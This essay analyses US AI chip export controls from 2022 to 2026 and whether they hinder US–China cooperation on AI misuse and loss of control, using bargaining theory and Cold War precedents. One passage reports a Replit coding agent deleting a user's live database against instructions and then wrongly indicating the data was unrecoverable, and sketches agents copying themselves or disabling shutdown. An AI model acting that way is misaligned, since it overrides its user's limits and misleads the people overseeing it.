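# US Chip Export Controls and Cooperation with China on AI Misuse and Loss of Control

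## The chip controls, the shared threats and the question

Since October 2022 the United States has required companies to get a licence, which it often refuses, before they sell China advanced AI chips or the equipment for making them. Since 2023 it has also sought China's help against two dangers to both countries: criminals or terrorists may use AI to cause great harm, and people may lose control of AI systems. Chinese critics object that the two policies contradict each other. Some describe talks on AI safety as another way for the United States to contain China, or hold back its development.

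The dispute is about whether the United States can credibly offer to cooperate while the chip controls remain in place, how far the Chinese accusation is justified, and whether an agreement would require the United States to ease the controls. The answers depend heavily on what the controls restrict and what their designers intended.

### Why chips are a point of control

To train an AI model, developers run enormous numbers of arithmetic operations over text, images or other data and adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, a little at each step. Running the finished model takes the same kind of hardware. This computing power is usually called compute. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*, written by lawyers, divides AI development into building the model, training it on data and obtaining the hardware. It divides the hardware into logic chips,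 which do the arithmetic, and memory chips, which the logic chips need nearby.

Hardware is the easiest of these for a government to police. Researchers publish model designs, and data can be sent as files, but a chip is a physical object that very few companies can make. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most of the chips on which developers train large models. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them. Two South Korean companies and one American company supply most of the fast memory they use, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the finest circuits.

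Most of these companies are outside the United States, but American law applies to them through the foreign direct product rule. The rule covers items that foreign companies make abroad with American software, technology or equipment, even if the items contain no American parts. Since nearly every advanced chip factory depends on such tools, the US government can forbid a sale from Taiwan to China much as it can forbid one from California.

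### The controls from 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, issued the first package on 7 October 2022. *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), its press release that day, listed nine measures. Exporters now needed a licence to send China high-performance AI chips, computers that contained them, or goods for a Chinese supercomputer. They also needed a licence to supply Chinese factories that made logic chips at 16 nanometres or below (a smaller figure means a more advanced process), and BIS would presume against granting it if the factory had a Chinese owner. Americans could no longer help such factories without permission. The measures took effect in stages on 7, 12 and 21 October.

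Nvidia responded by slowing the connections between chips, one of the features the 2022 limits measured, and selling the modified versions in China. BIS closed this loophole on 17 October 2023 with its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) and a companion rule on chipmaking equipment. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, BIS replaced the connection speed criterion with performance density, which relates a chip's computing power to its area. BIS also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries, to stop buyers from routing chips through third countries, and added 13 organisations to the Entity List, a register of foreign parties that Americans may not supply without a licence.

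The next round of controls, on 2 December 2024, concerned China's capacity to make its own chips. In *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory for the first time and claimed jurisdiction over much more foreign-made chipmaking equipment. It also listed over 140 more organisations. BIS described the purpose as limiting China's "ability to indigenize the production of advanced technologies", according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing*.

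In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS announced the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) explains that 18 allies and partners could buy freely, many other countries could buy up to a national cap, and BIS would presume against sales to the most sensitive destinations. The rule also covered the parameters of the most advanced closed models. Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025) reported that Nvidia called the rule "unprecedented and misguided". In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it, but no replacement came for a year. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes that in May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, classed the non-enforcement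 announcement as a rule that could not formally take effect until the administration had submitted it.

Policy on direct sales to China reversed more than once in the same period. In April 2025 the administration required Nvidia to get a licence for the H20, a chip the company had designed to stay under the 2023 limits, which halted sales. In July it told Nvidia it would grant the licences. In December President Trump said he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with a quarter of the proceeds going to the US government.

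BIS changed its licensing policy to match in January 2026. According to Compute Law Blog, BIS would review case by case any direct export from the United States of a chip with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, while most other sales to China remained barred. TPP is roughly the number of operations a chip performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H200 performs nearly 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000. That is more than six times the TPP of the H20, whose sale Washington had blocked nine months earlier. The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) reports that limited H200 shipments followed under licence.

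None of these rules clearly stopped Chinese companies from renting chips they could not buy. The Tech Portal reports that Chinese companies leased time on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in Southeast Asian data centres. BIS had advised that a company providing computing capacity is not exporting anything to the user. Attention had focused on Megaspeed, a Singapore firm with Malaysian data centres, which had spent over $4.8 billion on Nvidia hardware in two years. Megaspeed denies diverting chips to China.

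BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), announced on 15 November 2026 and in force since 19 November, restricts chip exports to data centres that rent out compute. Exporters need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's estimate that this equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips. Operators cannot avoid the limit by splitting capacity between linked sites. Those that already exceeded it have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or face future export restrictions.

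BIS also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. *Controls In The Cloud* (Holland & Knight, 2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved parties, although BIS does not name that country in its summary. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt from the five-country requirement if the exporter files reports. *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (National Law Review, 2026) describes these reports as monthly. That exemption does not cover the worldwide limit on serving Chinese customers, which has a separate exemption for systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops and social media companies. The same rule formally ended the Diffusion Rule.

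The new rule may not last in its present form. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had earlier urged Congress to pass a Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it lacked the power to regulate remote access services. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the controls as having expanded "in fits and starts" since 2022. That is fair, because the controls on making chips and on third countries have mostly tightened, while the limit on what China may buy directly has been both raised and lowered.

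### A military aim and a wider one

Officials have given two kinds of reason for all this, and they have different consequences for any deal with Beijing.

The military reason appears in nearly every official text. In October 2022 BIS tied the controls to China's weapons of mass destruction, autonomous military systems, speed of military planning and surveillance of its citizens. Alan Estevez, who then ran the bureau, described his task as keeping "sensitive technologies with military applications" from China's military, intelligence and security services. BIS said the 2023 rules restricted chips "critical for military advantage". In the 2026 rule the bureau cites weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage, the theft of algorithms and disinformation.

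Three weeks before the first package, President Biden's national security adviser set out a broader aim. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) told a technology conference that the United States had previously tried to stay only "a couple of generations ahead" of its competitors in key technologies, but that for foundational ones such as advanced logic and memory chips, "we must maintain as large of a lead ...". With the sanctions on Russia in mind, he added that export controls could impose costs on adversaries as well as prevent harm. The broader aim continued under the next administration. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, praised the November 2026 rule for helping to keep American leadership in AI, according to National Herald's *US tightens AI chip curbs to block China’s remote access*.

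If the aim is only to keep certain capabilities from the Chinese military, Washington could in principle relax a control in return for reliable assurances about who uses the chips and for what. Such assurances would not be enough if the aim is to keep the largest possible lead, because civilian progress in China also narrows it. The two aims are hard to separate because AI is a general technology. A model that a shopping company trains to write software may also help someone find weaknesses in a power grid. BIS allows for some harmless uses, such as through its exemption for recommendation systems. But its limit on rented compute applies to every large Chinese customer, with or without military ties, and BIS says it wants to hinder these companies from training advanced models. The official reasons are military, but the limit is broad enough to also help maintain the general US lead.

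Sullivan thought this still left room for diplomacy. In a later interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he described the Biden administration's approach as to "compete like hell" while using intensive contact to keep the competition from turning into conflict.

### The two shared threats

Washington and Beijing have a common interest in preventing misuse, the deliberate harmful use of AI, by criminals, terrorists and other groups outside government control. This leaves out much of what BIS cites in its rules, such as espionage and weapons development by the Chinese state, which threaten the United States but not China. In August 2025 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, reported that one hacker had used its coding agent to break into at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, steal their data and draft ransom demands, some above $500,000.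 A coding agent is a program that carries out multi-step tasks on a computer, and work of this kind had previously taken a team. A group seeking help with a pathogen would present the same problem, with far more lives at stake.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside human direction in a way that people cannot readily stop. A small case from July 2025 illustrates the first half of that definition. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit and had told it to make no further changes. The agent deleted his live database anyway, and its messages then wrongly indicated that he could not restore the data. He could, so the damage was brief. The worry is that more capable agents, running for long periods with access to many machines, might copy their own software elsewhere or disable the means of shutting them down. This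 could happen without anyone intending it, so a government cannot deter it as it would deter an enemy.

Neither government can contain these dangers alone, mainly because its authority stops at its own developers and data centres. A criminal whom an American company turns away can try a Chinese model, and vice versa. Companies in both countries also publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify, and no authority can recall the copies. An agent that escaped from a laboratory in one country could be running on rented servers in another within minutes, and the people trying to stop it would need information that only its developer had. One government can see little of this on its own, as Washington's difficulty in finding out who rents chips in Malaysia suggests.

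Supporters of the controls can reply that fewer advanced chips in China means fewer places where a dangerous model could originate. This is a good argument while Chinese developers remain well behind. But the controls don't protect against a failure in an American laboratory, or against Chinese models that are already good enough to help criminals.

### Three meanings of "obstacle"

In November 2026, the administration issued its rule on rented compute as President Trump was leaving for Asia, Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* noted. The rule took effect later that week, on the day he met President Xi in Shenzhen. Two months earlier, the US and Chinese governments had agreed to hold official talks on AI. Someone who calls the controls an obstacle to those talks could be making any of three claims.

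The boldest claim is that no agreement is possible while the controls stand. On this view, Beijing will not sign anything on AI safety with a government that is trying to hold back China's AI industry. A single substantive agreement reached while the controls are in force would refute this. A promise to meet again would hardly count, since it commits neither side to do anything about AI.

A more modest claim is that the controls limit agreement to easy matters. On this view, the governments might set up a contact line for accidents, settle on common definitions or exchange safety tests they have already published, because these steps require little of either side and reveal little. They would not let each other's inspectors into data centres or accept limits on training large models. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) includes remarks that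 fit this reading. It quotes George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group, who expected both sides to "pick something relatively easy to start" and thought farm trade simpler than AI or chips. But Chen was talking about which issues the two countries would take up first, and he did not claim that the chip rules made AI hard.

The remaining possibility is that Beijing would accept demanding safety commitments, but only if Washington eased the controls in return, an arrangement known as chips for safety. The H200 decision shows that Washington is willing to ease the controls in exchange for something. But it publicly asked for a share of the revenue, so the decision provides little evidence of what safety commitments Beijing would make.

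If the record contained only agreements that required little of either government, it would not settle which of these claims was right. Such a record could arise because distrust would limit cooperation even after the controls were eased, because Beijing was holding out for easing it had not received, or because ordinary rivalry kept both governments cautious and the controls made no difference. Distinguishing these explanations requires evidence of what Beijing did when the controls tightened or loosened, what it asked for in return for commitments, and how rival states behaved in earlier cases where one restricted the other's technology.

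## What bargaining theory says about offering cooperation while imposing restrictions

Political scientists have studied why governments fail to reach agreements that would benefit both sides. Most of this work is about arms races, wars and trade sanctions, so it applies to AI talks only by analogy. It offers several reasons why Beijing might refuse a safety agreement while the chip controls stand, and whether easing the controls would help depends on which reasons apply.

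### The security dilemma and how a government shows good intentions

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, began with Rousseau's story of a group of hunters. If every hunter stays at his post, they trap a stag and all eat well, but if one runs after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag, but one who suspects that his neighbour will leave does better to leave first. Jervis's equivalent ranking for states, from best to worst, is mutual disarmament, being armed while the other side is disarmed, an arms race, and being disarmed while the other side is armed.

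Unlike the hunters, states face what Jervis calls the security dilemma, in which much of what a state does to protect itself makes other states less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could raid any coast and cut off any country's trade, whatever British ministers intended.

In AI talks, the worst outcome for China would be to cooperate alone. Its developers might disclose how they test their models and how much compute they use, and American officials might then use this information to write the next set of controls. The worst outcome for the United States would be to relax the controls, or share its own testing methods, and later find that it had helped the Chinese military. Jervis thought fear of such exploitation was the main force behind the security dilemma. A state that can survive being cheated can wait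 to see what the other side does, whereas a vulnerable one reacts to the first ambiguous sign. The chip controls can therefore make China less willing to cooperate, both because they are evidence about American intentions and because they leave China more vulnerable if those intentions turn out to be bad.

A government can encourage cooperation by offering the other side more from it, reducing what the other side would lose if betrayed, or making deadlock worse for it. Jervis warned that the other side can still refuse to cooperate unless the pressure makes deadlock its worst possible outcome. It may also conclude that the state applying the pressure is aggressive. He preferred reducing the other side's vulnerability. Around 1960, for instance, some American defence analysts argued that both countries would benefit if the Soviet Union protected its missiles against attack. The United States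 would give up some ability to harm its rival, but cooperation would become more likely.

This is a good theoretical argument for easing the chip controls, but Jervis added in a footnote that giving the other side more helps only if the gains do not make it a greater threat later. An advanced chip adds to what its owner can do, unlike a hardened silo, which protects a missile without making it more destructive.

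Jervis also thought that the dilemma almost disappears when people can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A country that builds only forts shows that it is not planning an attack, because forts cannot invade anybody. *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (Kot 2025), an Oxford master's thesis, applies this idea to chips. Kot argues that how easily outsiders can separate civilian from military uses depends on the country as well as the technology. It is harder where the state can direct private companies and where civilian and military industries are closely connected. From the 1990s, US policy was to approve dual-use exports to civilian users in China and refuse those that would directly and significantly strengthen its military. Kot traces how US officials came to see this distinction as unworkable and moved towards limits on the whole country, as the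 Chinese government tied business and the armed forces more closely together. The thesis relies on a single case, and Kot cautions against reading too much into it.

If Kot is right, each government has trouble convincing the other that its aims are as limited as it says. Washington cannot easily check a Chinese promise that chips will serve only civilians, and Beijing has little reason to believe that the controls have only a military purpose when they also restrict civilian companies. Janet Yellen, then Treasury secretary, said in 2023 that the United States had not designed the controls to stifle China's economic modernisation. Kot contrasts this with an analyst's view that the controls openly blocked China from becoming an advanced economic peer.

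A government that did want to stifle China's economy could make statements like Yellen's too. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, worked out when an action can show good intentions. The action has to require a sacrifice or a risk, and trustworthy governments have to be more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation. If Washington promised never to use information from the talks in setting export rules, Beijing would learn nothing, because a government that planned to use the information that way would gladly make the same promise. Giving Beijing tests that exposed weaknesses in American models, before receiving anything, would be better evidence, because a government looking only for an advantage would hesitate to do it. *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* reports laboratory experiments that strongly supported the direction of the effects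 Kydd predicted, although the players, unlike governments, did not answer to legislatures or command armies.

In Kydd's theory, players are either trustworthy or untrustworthy, and the United States may not fit either description. It could sincerely want to prevent AI accidents and be equally determined to keep China behind in chips. China therefore most needs to know whether the United States would misuse the talks, which is a narrower question than whether it is friendly. Washington might be able to show that it would not misuse them, even if it left the chip rules unchanged.

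The United States also has to interpret Chinese objections correctly. Jervis recalls that in 1949 Secretary of State Dean Acheson told senators that the NATO treaty threatened only aggressors, and that a nation which felt targeted should remember that the guilty flee when no one pursues them. An American official who thinks this way about the chip controls will treat each Chinese complaint as a sign of military ambition. But Jervis thought the opposite mistake could be just as serious. In the 1930s, British leaders treated Hitler as an insecure statesman with limited grievances, and their conciliation helped bring on a war that devastated Europe.

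### Promises that neither government can guarantee

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, objected that the security dilemma does not by itself explain why negotiations fail. War is costly for both sides, so there should nearly always be a settlement that both would have preferred to fighting. If one country's weapons frighten another, a theory of war still has to explain why the two could not reach a settlement.

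Fearon found two convincing answers. One is that leaders know things about their own strength and determination that others do not, and have reason to misrepresent them to get better terms. The other is the commitment problem, in which two sides cannot reach a bargain they would both prefer because at least one would later have an incentive to break it. He found a third answer, that some disputed issues cannot be divided, less convincing because governments can usually add payments or bring in other issues. Powell (2006) argued that disputes over these supposedly indivisible issues are really commitment problems.

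Fearon was writing about war, but the same commitment problem can affect any agreement that no court will enforce. A US president cannot bind a successor and may change his own mind, as President Trump did about the H20 in 2025. Chinese officials considering an offer of chips in return for safety commitments therefore have to ask how long the chips would keep coming.

China's side of such a bargain has a similar weakness. Washington cannot take back advanced chips once they are in Chinese data centres, yet the safety commitments it received in exchange would need to last for years. China could also promise to keep the chips away from its military, but its circumstances and leaders may change too. Whichever government delivers first loses some of its power to make the other keep its promises.

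The controls could be a response to this problem. Fearon argues that a state may start a preventive war, attacking a rising rival before it becomes stronger, because the rival cannot credibly promise not to exploit its strength later. Export controls apply a much milder version of this logic by slowing the rival down instead of relying on its promises. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to the period before one country develops artificial superintelligence and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war. That conclusion depends on assumptions about how much power such a system would give a country, but the argument shows why a commitment problem might become harder to solve as AI improves.

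If the main obstacle is mistrust, the problem Jervis emphasises, a generous enough gesture could change China's view of American intentions. If it is commitment, the problem Fearon emphasises, even a sincere American government may fail to persuade China, because the next administration might not keep its promises. An agreement would need terms that both sides had continuing reasons to honour.

### Why rivals concede little under pressure

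Governments also care about relative gains, meaning how much they gain compared with a rival. Even if an agreement leaves both countries better off, the one that gains less may worry that the other will use its advantage in a later dispute.

Drezner (1999), in *The Sanctions Paradox*, used this idea to explain why economic pressure works better on friends than on enemies. He began by contrasting two cases from the early 1990s. United Nations sanctions cost Iraq about half its pre-war national product but did not make it surrender any of Kuwait. When the United States withheld $10 billion in loan guarantees from Israel, a new Israeli government agreed to freeze settlement building in return for them.

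In Drezner's model, how much a sanctioned country concedes depends partly on how much future conflict the two countries expect. A government that expects more disputes with a rival is more willing to impose sanctions, even at considerable cost to itself, but the rival is also less willing to give in. Each concession is an immediate loss, gives its opponent more leverage in the next dispute and makes it look weak. The model predicts that adversaries will make minor concessions if sanctions cost them slightly more than they cost the country imposing them, and moderate concessions if the gap is large. An ally facing a similarly large gap should make significant concessions.

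Drezner tested this statistically and by studying Russian pressure on fourteen former Soviet states, among which Russia's allies conceded far more than its adversaries did. He noted that most of the sanctions in his data dated from the Cold War. He also treated the expectation of conflict as fixed, although a dispute over sanctions might change it.

The chip controls don't fit this theory well. Drezner defines economic coercion as disrupting trade, or threatening to, unless the other country meets a stated political demand. BIS has mainly justified the controls as a way to deny China military capabilities, rather than as a penalty that China could end by changing a particular policy, so China has nothing specific to concede.

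If Washington offered chips in exchange for safety commitments, the controls would become closer to coercion in Drezner's sense, and Beijing would have reason to worry about the precedent. If Beijing admitted foreign inspectors to get chips this year, Washington might use chips to demand something else next year. A safety agreement differs from an ordinary concession because China would benefit from it directly. Drezner's results therefore do not show that Beijing would refuse, but they suggest it would find the same commitments harder to accept if they looked like a concession made to get chips.

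### Linking chips to safety

Linkage means making agreement on one issue depend on concessions on another. Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, noted that most of the well-known linkages of their time seemed to be attempts to use strength in one area to get more in another. The rivals Drezner describes would resist this kind of linkage.

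Tollison and Willett also identified a friendlier reason for linking issues, which they took from the economics of exchange. People trade when each wants what the other has more than what he gives up, and governments can trade across issues in the same way. A country that would lose slightly from an agreement on one subject may accept it together with another agreement from which it gains a lot. Linkage can therefore make agreements possible that would fail separately.

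Trading chips for safety commitments would work in this way if China valued additional chips more than the United States minded giving them up, which depends on the aim of the controls. If the aim is military, and American officials can verify that a chip will serve civilians, the United States gives up little by allowing the sale. If the aim is the largest possible lead over China, China's gain from an additional chip is roughly the United States' loss, and chip sales create little value for the two governments to share. The United States might still make the trade, but only if the safety commitments were worth enough to make up for that loss.

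Linkage can also put cooperation at risk. Carraro and Marchiori (2004), in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, found that linking negotiations on a shared problem, such as the environment, to negotiations on an economic issue may bring more countries into cooperation on the shared problem but reduce cooperation on the economic issue. With only two countries, the equivalent risk is that a dispute over chips would halt safety work that could have continued by itself. This is the main argument for negotiating the two issues in separate forums, with neither depending on the other.

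Jervis's *Realism, Neoliberalism, and Cooperation* argues that the competing schools of international relations disagree less about how much conflict exists than about how much of it is unnecessary. Reassurance should help a great deal if China overestimates American hostility. But if the United States does want to keep China as far behind as possible, China's fear is accurate and reassurance cannot remove it. The two governments could then cooperate only where neither could gain much by exploiting the other.

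### An illustrative example

A simple calculation shows how these arguments interact. The numbers are invented and only their relationships matter.

Suppose that China would gain S = 10 from a safety agreement, because it would reduce the danger from criminals and from AI systems that escape human control. China would lose K = 6 through the restraint and disclosure the agreement requires. It also assigns probability p to the United States exploiting the talks, in which case China would lose a further D = 8. The agreement's expected value to China is S − K − pD, so China accepts if p is below (S − K)/D, which is 0.5.

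The controls matter here mainly because they can raise p. If p starts at 0.25, the agreement is worth 10 − 6 − 2 = 2 to China, and it accepts. If a new round of controls convinces China that the United States uses every contact for advantage, p might rise to 0.6. The agreement would then be worth 10 − 6 − 4.8 = −0.8, and China would refuse even though the danger has not changed.

So a shared danger does not guarantee agreement, although a large enough one can overcome distrust. If S were 20, China would accept even if it were certain that the United States would exploit the talks. But S depends on what Chinese leaders believe about the danger, and it includes only the protection that the agreement adds. If American companies would take precautions worth 3 to China even without an agreement, S would fall to 7, and China would accept only if p were below 0.125.

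Concern about relative gains also lowers the threshold. Suppose the United States would gain 8 from the agreement and China counted a quarter of that as its own loss. The agreement would then be worth 2 less to China, which would accept only if p were below 0.25.

Small agreements require less trust. A contact line for accidents might have S = 2, K = 1 and D = 1, in which case China would accept no matter how likely it thought exploitation was. Jervis recommended dividing large bargains into small ones because each side can then see whether the other has kept its word, and loses little if it has not. The example gives some support to the view that controls limit cooperation to easy matters, but it also suggests that a series of easy agreements could gradually reduce p and make a more demanding one possible.

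China may refuse a good agreement in the hope of getting a better one. Jervis saw this danger in reassurance, because a government that seems to need an agreement badly invites the other to demand more. If p is again 0.25, the agreement is worth A = 2 to China. Suppose eased chip controls would be worth another E = 6. If China refuses, the United States gives in with probability q and offers both, for a total of 8. Otherwise there is no agreement and China gets nothing. Refusing is the better choice if q × (A + E) > A, or equivalently if q > A/(A + E).

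| Situation | Value of the agreement (A) | Value of easing (E) | China holds out if q exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2 | 6 | 0.25 |
| The danger is greater | 6 | 6 | 0.50 |
| China expects easing to be reversed half the time | 2 | 3 | 0.40 |

In the starting case, China holds out if it thinks the chance of success, q, is more than one in four. An official in Beijing who saw Washington block the H20 and then allow the H200 could reasonably conclude that American restrictions give way under pressure. If that raised China's estimate of q from 0.2 to 0.35, China would refuse an agreement it would otherwise have accepted.

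Frequent reversals also weaken China's reason to hold out, because they make any easing look temporary. If China expects the United States to reverse it half the time, E falls to 3 and China holds out only if q is above 0.4, so at q = 0.35 it would now accept. Which effect is stronger depends on the pattern of reversals. A rival learns to wait when a government restricts sales and then gives in, and to discount offers when the government permits sales and then withdraws permission.

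Discounted offers are also a problem for the United States. An offer to ease the controls could persuade China to accept up to 6 units of additional restraint or disclosure if E = 6, but only up to 3 if E = 3, so Washington would be giving up the same chips for weaker commitments. Easing could still help if distrust were the only obstacle. At p = 0.6, the agreement was worth −0.8 to China, so a reliable concession worth 1 would make it acceptable. The chip rules are well suited to such small concessions because BIS can raise or lower a performance limit.

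### What the example leaves out

The example treats China and the United States as single actors, each with one estimate of p. But a Chinese science official may want an agreement that the security services oppose, and Congress may block an easing of controls that a president has promised. Domestic politics can also make a divisible issue indivisible, and Fearon thought apparent indivisibility came from there rather than from the issues themselves. For example, BIS could raise a chip limit slightly, but the president's critics might attack a small increase as fiercely as a large one.

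Verification would change several of the numbers at once. Jervis argued that inspections make cooperation easier by relieving immediate worries and giving warning of later dangers, even though they cannot guarantee future intentions. Suppose that inspections cut p from 0.6 to 0.3 but raised K from 6 to 7, because China had to disclose more. The agreement would then be worth 0.6 instead of −0.8, and China would accept it. But inspectors may also learn things useful for writing export controls, which would raise D. Inspections help China only if the benefit of reduced suspicion outweighs the harm from revealing information the United States could exploit.

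The model's most important simplification is that China gets only one chance to accept. If China could instead refuse, wait to see whether the United States gave in, and otherwise accept the original agreement with only a tenth of its value lost to the delay, it would have more reason to hold out. In the starting case, China would do better by holding out if q were above about 0.03, compared with 0.25 when refusal ends the talks. An offer that is always available therefore gives China very little reason to accept it today. A deadline would counter this only if China believed that the offer would expire. If the shared danger is serious, China might doubt that, because it would know that the United States had its own reasons to renew the offer after the deadline.

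## Earlier cases of cooperation under export controls

For more than forty years the United States restricted technology sales to the Soviet Union, and for much of that time it also negotiated with Moscow over nuclear weapons. Since the 1980s it has eased restrictions on China several times in return for promises. The relevant facts in each case are which restriction was in force, what the two sides agreed, whether either side had made the agreement conditional on the restriction, and whether the agreement lasted.

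### The Western embargo and nuclear agreements with Moscow

Congress passed the first peacetime US export controls in 1949. The controls depended on European help because countries such as West Germany traded more with Eastern Europe than the United States did, according to a review in the online magazine Phenomenal World of Mario Daniels and John Krige's history of export controls. The United States and its allies therefore formed the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. Its members agreed on lists of weapons, nuclear equipment and industrial goods with military uses to keep from communist countries. CoCom lasted until 1994.

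During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up an emergency hotline. In August they and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Neither agreement dealt with the embargo, which continued. Chris McGuire, who worked on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Biden, argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that the crisis made these agreements possible. He says nuclear negotiations had achieved nothing substantive before it and Chinese leaders have had no comparable scare. His claim about earlier negotiations is nearly right, but in 1959 Washington and Moscow had joined ten other countries in a treaty that banned nuclear explosions in Antarctica and allowed inspections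 there.

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) went further. In May 1972 the two countries froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers for five years and limited their defences against ballistic missiles. President Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger wanted Moscow to see arms control and trade as connected. Washington eased export controls in these years, but the SALT agreements contained no promises about trade. By the mid-1970s, critics in Congress and the Defense Department complained that Moscow was using better relations as cover for a military build-up. Presidents Carter and Brezhnev signed a second agreement, SALT II, in June 1979. After Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan that December, Carter asked the Senate to postpone ratification and restricted sales of grain and advanced technology. Both governments still broadly observed the SALT II limits until 1986.

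The most intrusive agreement came while Washington was tightening the embargo. In 1987 American politicians were furious to learn that a Toshiba subsidiary had sold the Soviet Union machine tools for making quieter submarine propellers. That December, President Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. Both countries destroyed their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and each let the other station inspectors outside one of its missile plants. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. This Joint Verification Experiment helped later arms control agreements, according to Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*

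They also mention the Open Skies Treaty, which lets countries fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another. The observed country may inspect the aircraft beforehand to check that it carries only the agreed sensors, or supply its own aircraft instead. Similar rules could ease the worry that AI inspectors would collect information useful for writing export controls.

These cases show that a technology embargo does not always prevent rivals from agreeing on a shared danger. The INF inspections also show that rivals can agree on difficult matters under an embargo. But CoCom was in force throughout, so nobody can say how much more the two countries would have agreed on without it. Gorbachev also had a strong reason of his own to make concessions, because military spending was a heavy burden on the Soviet economy.

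### Locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a coded lock that stops people from setting off a nuclear weapon without authority. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) records President Kennedy's decision to buy these locks for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, including those held for allied forces. The United States also wanted the Soviet Union to have such locks, since an unauthorised Soviet launch could have started a war.

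In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for nuclear weapon locks with Moscow on its own initiative, while the embargo continued. Bucknall and colleagues say this was possible because both countries clearly gained from preventing accidents and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing weapon secrets.

Earlier contact between American and Soviet specialists also helped, according to RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025). The lack of such contact hampered similar cooperation with China and Pakistan, even where circumstances favoured it. American officials had another reason to refuse Pakistan. If its leaders had more confidence in their control over the weapons, they might keep them ready for use at shorter notice, which could increase the overall danger.

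Methods for making AI safer can have similar side effects. RAND points out that a test of how well a model helps with cyberattacks can also be used to train the model to give that help. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models to give answers that people rate highly, makes them more useful as well as better behaved. RAND therefore suggests that the two countries begin with risk management and incident reporting.

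The nuclear locks were easier to share because they were separate from the explosive, so they made a Soviet bomb safer without making it more powerful. Few AI safety techniques are sure to make a system safer without also making it more capable. But the history is a good reason to keep specialists talking even when their governments have no agreement to sign, since the contacts may be useful later.

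### The Jackson-Vanik amendment

In October 1972 the Nixon administration signed a trade agreement that promised Soviet goods the same tariffs as goods from most other countries. Moscow had recently imposed a heavy tax on educated emigrants, most of them Jews hoping to leave for Israel. Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik responded with an amendment that denied normal tariffs and government credits to communist countries that restricted emigration. It became law in January 1975.

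Kissinger had preferred to press Moscow privately. In October 1974 he and Jackson exchanged letters about what the Soviet authorities would do, and Jackson announced that he expected at least 60,000 emigrants a year. Moscow denied having given such assurances, and in January 1975 it rejected the trade agreement. Jewish emigration fell from about 35,000 in 1973 to about 13,000 in 1975.

The amendment was only one cause. Emigration had begun to fall before the amendment passed, and Congress had also capped credits to the Soviet Union at $300 million over four years, which made the agreement less valuable to Moscow. Still, the episode fits Drezner's prediction that rivals resist concessions that would make them look weak. Moscow had tolerated substantial emigration while it could present this as its own decision. Beijing might likewise accept some outside scrutiny of its AI laboratories, but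 refuse it if American politicians described it as a condition for getting chips.

President Ford and Brezhnev had agreed on the outline of SALT II in November 1974, and their negotiators continued the arms talks after the trade agreement collapsed. Nobody had made arms control depend on emigration, so the collapse did not end the talks. This is the best historical support for keeping AI safety and export controls separate.

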